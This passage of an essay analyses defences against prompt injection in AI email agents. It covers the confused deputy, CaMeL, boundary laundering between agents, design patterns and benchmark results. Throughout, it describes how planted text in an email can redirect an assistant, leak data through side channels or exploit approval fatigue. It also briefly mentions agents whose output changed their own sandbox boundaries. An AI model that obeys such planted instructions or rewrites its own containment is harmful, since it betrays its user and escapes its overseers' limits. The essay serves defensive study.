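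This work shows that the third step describes how developers have usually built models, and that they could build them differently. But it doesn't supply the missing fix. The rotation marks the supplier's email as data, but the model still has to learn not to follow instructions in marked text. Unlike a parameterised query, the rotation doesn't guarantee that the separation will always hold.

Even better marking may never be enough. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that SQL has a formal grammar that lets software separate code from data, while natural language has none. A database can also store O'Brien's name without understanding it, but Anna's assistant has to understand the supplier's email to find Ben's address, and any process that interprets the text can be influenced by what the attacker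 wrote. David C's conclusion therefore seems right for current models, although he presents it as a strong possibility, not a proof.

### The confused deputy

David C recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, which Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with his debugging output.

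The customer had no right to change the billing records, but the compiler did. It ran with permissions from both the company and the customer, and had no way to indicate which it was using at any moment. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. To name an output file, the customer would have to hand over a capability for it, and he had none for the billing records.

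Anna's assistant is in a similar position. It has her permission to read and send email, and it takes in text from people who don't have that permission. David C argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but not a language model, because the model can always mistake one person's wishes for another's.

Hardy's solution changed how permission reached the compiler, so that a misleading file name no longer mattered, even though the compiler was no better at judging names. Designers can try the same with a model if software outside it tracks where each piece of text came from. This is why David C puts most weight on deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary code enforces without relying on a model's judgement.

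### Reducing the model's privileges

One simple rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to those of that person. The supplier can email Anna but can't read her mailbox or write to her colleagues in her name, so once the assistant has read the supplier's email, it shouldn't be able to do either of those things. It could still show Anna a summary of the email.

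Narisetty and colleagues trace the rule to a 1977 security model by Kenneth Biba, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data may no longer change anything that requires more trust. If the assistant reads emails from both a colleague and a stranger, it could then do only what both of them are allowed to do, which will usually be very little.

Under this rule, a planted instruction can't make the assistant do anything its author wasn't already allowed to do. However, the software has to identify who wrote the text. An attacker may forge the sender's name or trick Anna into pasting his text into her own request, which most systems treat as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues found this step poorly specified in every system they surveyed.

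The rule also blocks Anna's own task, because the assistant has to read the supplier's email to find Ben's address and may not send anything after that. Designers can get around this by splitting the work so that the model that reads the email never decides what to do.

### How CaMeL works

Willison (2023) proposed such a split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes Anna's request and can use tools, but never sees the email. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. It stores its answer under a label, which the privileged model can use without seeing the answer.

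This prevents the model that sends email from following instructions in the planted text. But Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich noticed that the planted text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Ben's, and the privileged model will then send the agenda there.

In 2025 they proposed a design called CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL would handle Anna's request as follows.

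First, the privileged model writes a short program, based only on her request and a description of the available tools. In simplified form it might be:

`email = get_latest_email()`

`address = quarantined_model("Find Ben's address", email)`

`send_email(to=address, attachment=agenda)`

Second, an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The privileged model never receives the email or the address.

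Third, the interpreter labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything derived from a value inherits its labels, so the address from the supplier's email counts as untrusted.

Finally, the interpreter checks a security policy before it sends anything. The policy might allow email only to trusted recipients who have permission to read the attachment. If the address is already on Anna's list of trusted contacts, the interpreter sends the agenda. Otherwise it blocks the message or asks her to approve it.

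The planted text can still change the address, but it can't add a step to the program. It also can't remove the labels, because no model assigns them.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL removes the class of failure in which planted text causes an action that the plan didn't include or the policy forbids. Under the four tests, this failure is impossible if the interpreter works correctly, the labels and policies are right, and Anna's request is really hers. Cleverer wording doesn't help an attacker, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks. However, someone has to write the policies and revise them whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

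The assumption about the interpreter has already failed in one respect. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved in *The LLMbda Calculus* that, in a small formal language, changing untrusted data can't influence any value labelled as trusted. They also found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully achieve this, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a program marks an email as routine and changes the mark to urgent if the text mentions a deadline. If there is no deadline, the mark stays the same and may keep its trusted label, even though the email's text determined the result. Programmers can correct such an error, but nobody knows how to correct a model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

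Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two side channels in their own system. A side channel reveals information indirectly, such as through whether a program stops with an error.

The weakest part may be the request for approval. If Anna is asked to approve 20 messages a day and one in 2,000 is malicious, she will see a bad one about every 100 working days, and by then she may be approving them all without reading. Willison worries about this fatigue, and points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email when he was jet-lagged.

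Independent attempts to break designs of this kind are still scarce. Narisetty and colleagues tried to break Progent, a system that checks each use of a tool against a set of rules. They used a small open-weight model and part of AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and planted attacks for AI agents. Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack tailored to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time.

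This is encouraging, but the study tested only one kind of attack on one weak model, and the team concedes that the attack may have been poor. The team also works for a company that builds its security tools on this approach, and the study has not been peer-reviewed. Most of the 12 defences in the earlier retest failed against attackers who adapted to them, which is a good reason to test this approach harder too.

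### When one agent gives work to another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, but companies increasingly build systems in which one agent hands tasks to others. Suppose Anna's assistant passes all outgoing messages to a separate messaging agent. She asks it to send her team a summary of the supplier's email. The assistant's program inserts the summary into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads any text the attacker got into the summary.

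Untrusted text can become a trusted instruction when one agent passes it to another, even if both agents follow CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and built a working example. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents is vulnerable to it if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains material from a tool. This closely resembles a parameterised query, except that the gap is now in a message between two agents.

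They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, running 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the two inputs. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and one model, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without protection, so the zero success rate alone is weak evidence. The better evidence is that every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, which the new design blocks directly.

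### The cost in completed tasks

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers report that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

The loss was much larger with an older model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences on GPT-4o. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used its designers' published figures:

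| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

In the second row, planted instructions distracted the undefended assistant so often that it completed slightly fewer tasks than the protected one. The difference is within the margin of error, but it means the 29-point loss in the first row applies mainly when nobody is attacking.

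Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. These losses seem to shrink as models improve, although the trend was not perfectly regular.

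Most failures happened because the privileged model wrote the whole program before any data had been read. If the supplier's email refers to an earlier message for Ben's address, an ordinary assistant can look there, but a CaMeL assistant can do so only if the privileged model planned for that possibility. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as normal.

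### Simpler designs, and a switch

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six follow the principle that untrusted text an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only matches a request to an item on a fixed menu and never receives the result. Anna could ask it to show her unread email or turn on her out-of-office reply. The plan-then-execute pattern fixes the list of actions before the model reads anything, but the same model also carries out the plan, so planted text can still alter the content of a planned message.

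The map-reduce pattern uses a separate copy of the model for each document. If Anna wants all of this month's invoices sent to her accountant, a different copy reads each email and may answer only yes or no. At worst, a malicious email is classified as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a fake invoice.

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, and CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deletes the user's request before the model writes its final reply. This helps when the user has pasted in hostile text by mistake or is hostile.

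Some companies offer a blunter version of the same idea. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that turns off or limits features an attacker could use to get data out, including live web access, image support in responses, file downloads and Agent Mode. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and began offering it to personal users in June.

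In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. A request to a live page can leak data, for example if planted text gets the model to open an address that contains part of a private document. With stored copies, no request reaches the attacker's server, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model.

The guarantee covers only the features that OpenAI has switched off. Administrators can allow particular apps in Lockdown Mode, and if Anna's employer allows one that sends email, an attacker may again be able to use planted text to send data out. OpenAI also labels certain features as "Elevated Risk" where its protections are incomplete. These labels are only warnings, which rank near the bottom of safety engineering's lists of controls.

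For Anna's assistant, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | What planted text can no longer do | What it can still do | What Anna gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna approves every action | Act without her consent | Hide data in a message that she approves | Time, especially if she uses voice commands |
| Action selector | Reach the model at all | Mislead Anna if she reads the email herself | Summaries and flexible searches |
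| Plan-then-execute | Add a new kind of action | Change the recipient or text of a planned message | Steps that depend on what the email contains |
| Map-reduce | Affect how the assistant handles other emails | Get its own email wrongly classified | Tasks that don't divide into short, separate answers |
| Dual model | Give orders to the model with tools | Supply a false address or a doctored draft | Much the same as plan-then-execute |
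| CaMeL | Cause an unplanned action, or send data where the policy forbids it | Falsify a summary, or the text of a permitted message | Some completed tasks, and time spent on policies and approvals |
| Context minimisation | Shape the final reply, if it was in Anna's own request | Influence the first step | Replies that depend on her exact wording |
| Lockdown Mode | Send data out through the disabled features | Distort answers, or misuse any app still allowed | Live web pages, downloads and Agent Mode |

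A rougher guide is which abilities an assistant combines. Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. Anna's assistant has all three. Meta's "Rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these in a session unless a human approves.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel told a conference in June 2026 that both ideas were helpful but incomplete, because some attacks work with only two of the three. For instance, an assistant that can't contact outsiders could still delete Anna's email.

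Fogel also described failures of more traditional limits. Some companies had given their agents a list of approved commands, and attackers found everything they needed on the list. In other cases, an agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it. A limit that a model can rewrite depends on the model, so it isn't a deterministic safeguard.

### Harm that needs no forbidden action

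None of the designs that let a model read the supplier's email can guarantee that its summary is true. Suppose the planted text leads the assistant to report that the supplier has changed its bank account and that Anna's finance department has confirmed the change. Anna then makes the payment herself. The policy has nothing to block, because the assistant has taken no unauthorised action.

CaMeL's designers explicitly do not aim to prevent this kind of harm. Narisetty and colleagues expect it to grow as people act on more agent-written text. Bad advice is similar. If a planted review leads an assistant to recommend a poor hotel, the harm comes from a person trusting the recommendation.

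These designs also do little to prevent jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user. A prompt injection comes from an outsider whose text should carry no authority, but CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and builds its plan from it. If a user tricks the model into explaining how to make a poison, the harm comes from giving that user the answer. Limiting the model to the user's privileges doesn't help either, because it already has no more than that.

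There are two partial exceptions. If the harm requires a tool, removing the tool prevents it no matter who is instructing the agent, so an agent with no network access can't attack a website. A very narrow product can also avoid most jailbreaks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture shop's chatbot that accepts only requests resembling those on an approved list. If it also replied only with prepared text, it could never explain how to make a poison. But it also couldn't give open-ended answers, which are the reason people use a general assistant.

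### Do the limits defeat the purpose of an agent?

People use agents largely because an agent can read something and then decide what to do next. A critic could say that fixing the plan beforehand removes this ability. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) concede part of the point in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. A system that strictly separates planning from reading can't do a task whose steps are set out in untrusted data. For example, Anna's assistant couldn't follow the set-up instructions that the supplier had emailed.

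Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that email assistants seldom need to take instructions from the emails they read. Even a request such as "tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week" needs only a plan that can handle an unknown number of recipients. They doubt that general-purpose agents based on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and would rather build more limited agents that can. Their reply seems largely right for email assistants, but it is weaker for agents that have to explore unfamiliar websites or repair software.

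Many tasks fall in between. Anna might want the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar whenever an email contains an invitation. The privileged model can include that condition in its program, and the sender then decides whether an entry appears and what it contains. This does little harm, since anyone can already send her an invitation. A rule to pay every invoice that arrives would have the same structure but be far more dangerous, so someone has to judge what the sender should be able to cause, and then set a limit or ask for approval.

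Another challenge comes from defences that interfere less with the assistant's work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter in which a second model removes suspicious text from everything a tool returns. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the filter also stopped every attack, and the assistant completed 74 per cent of its tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 54 per cent for CaMeL. On those figures alone, a company would choose the filter.

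But the two zeros are different kinds of evidence. The filter is a language model that has to recognise each attack, and its designers warn that the attacks in these benchmarks are weak. On another benchmark 16 per cent of attacks got through, though the designers attribute this partly to harmless-looking tools that the benchmark counts as attacks. CaMeL's zero follows from its design, provided its assumptions hold, so better-written attacks should fail too. A company could reasonably prefer the filter where a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, and accept CaMeL's drawbacks where one leaked file would be serious.

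Users can also tighten the limits only when they need to. OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most people and intends it for those with unusual security needs, such as executives, or for moments when someone is handling sensitive information. This preserves most of the product's usefulness, but the protection depends on Anna recognising a sensitive moment before she opens the supplier's email.
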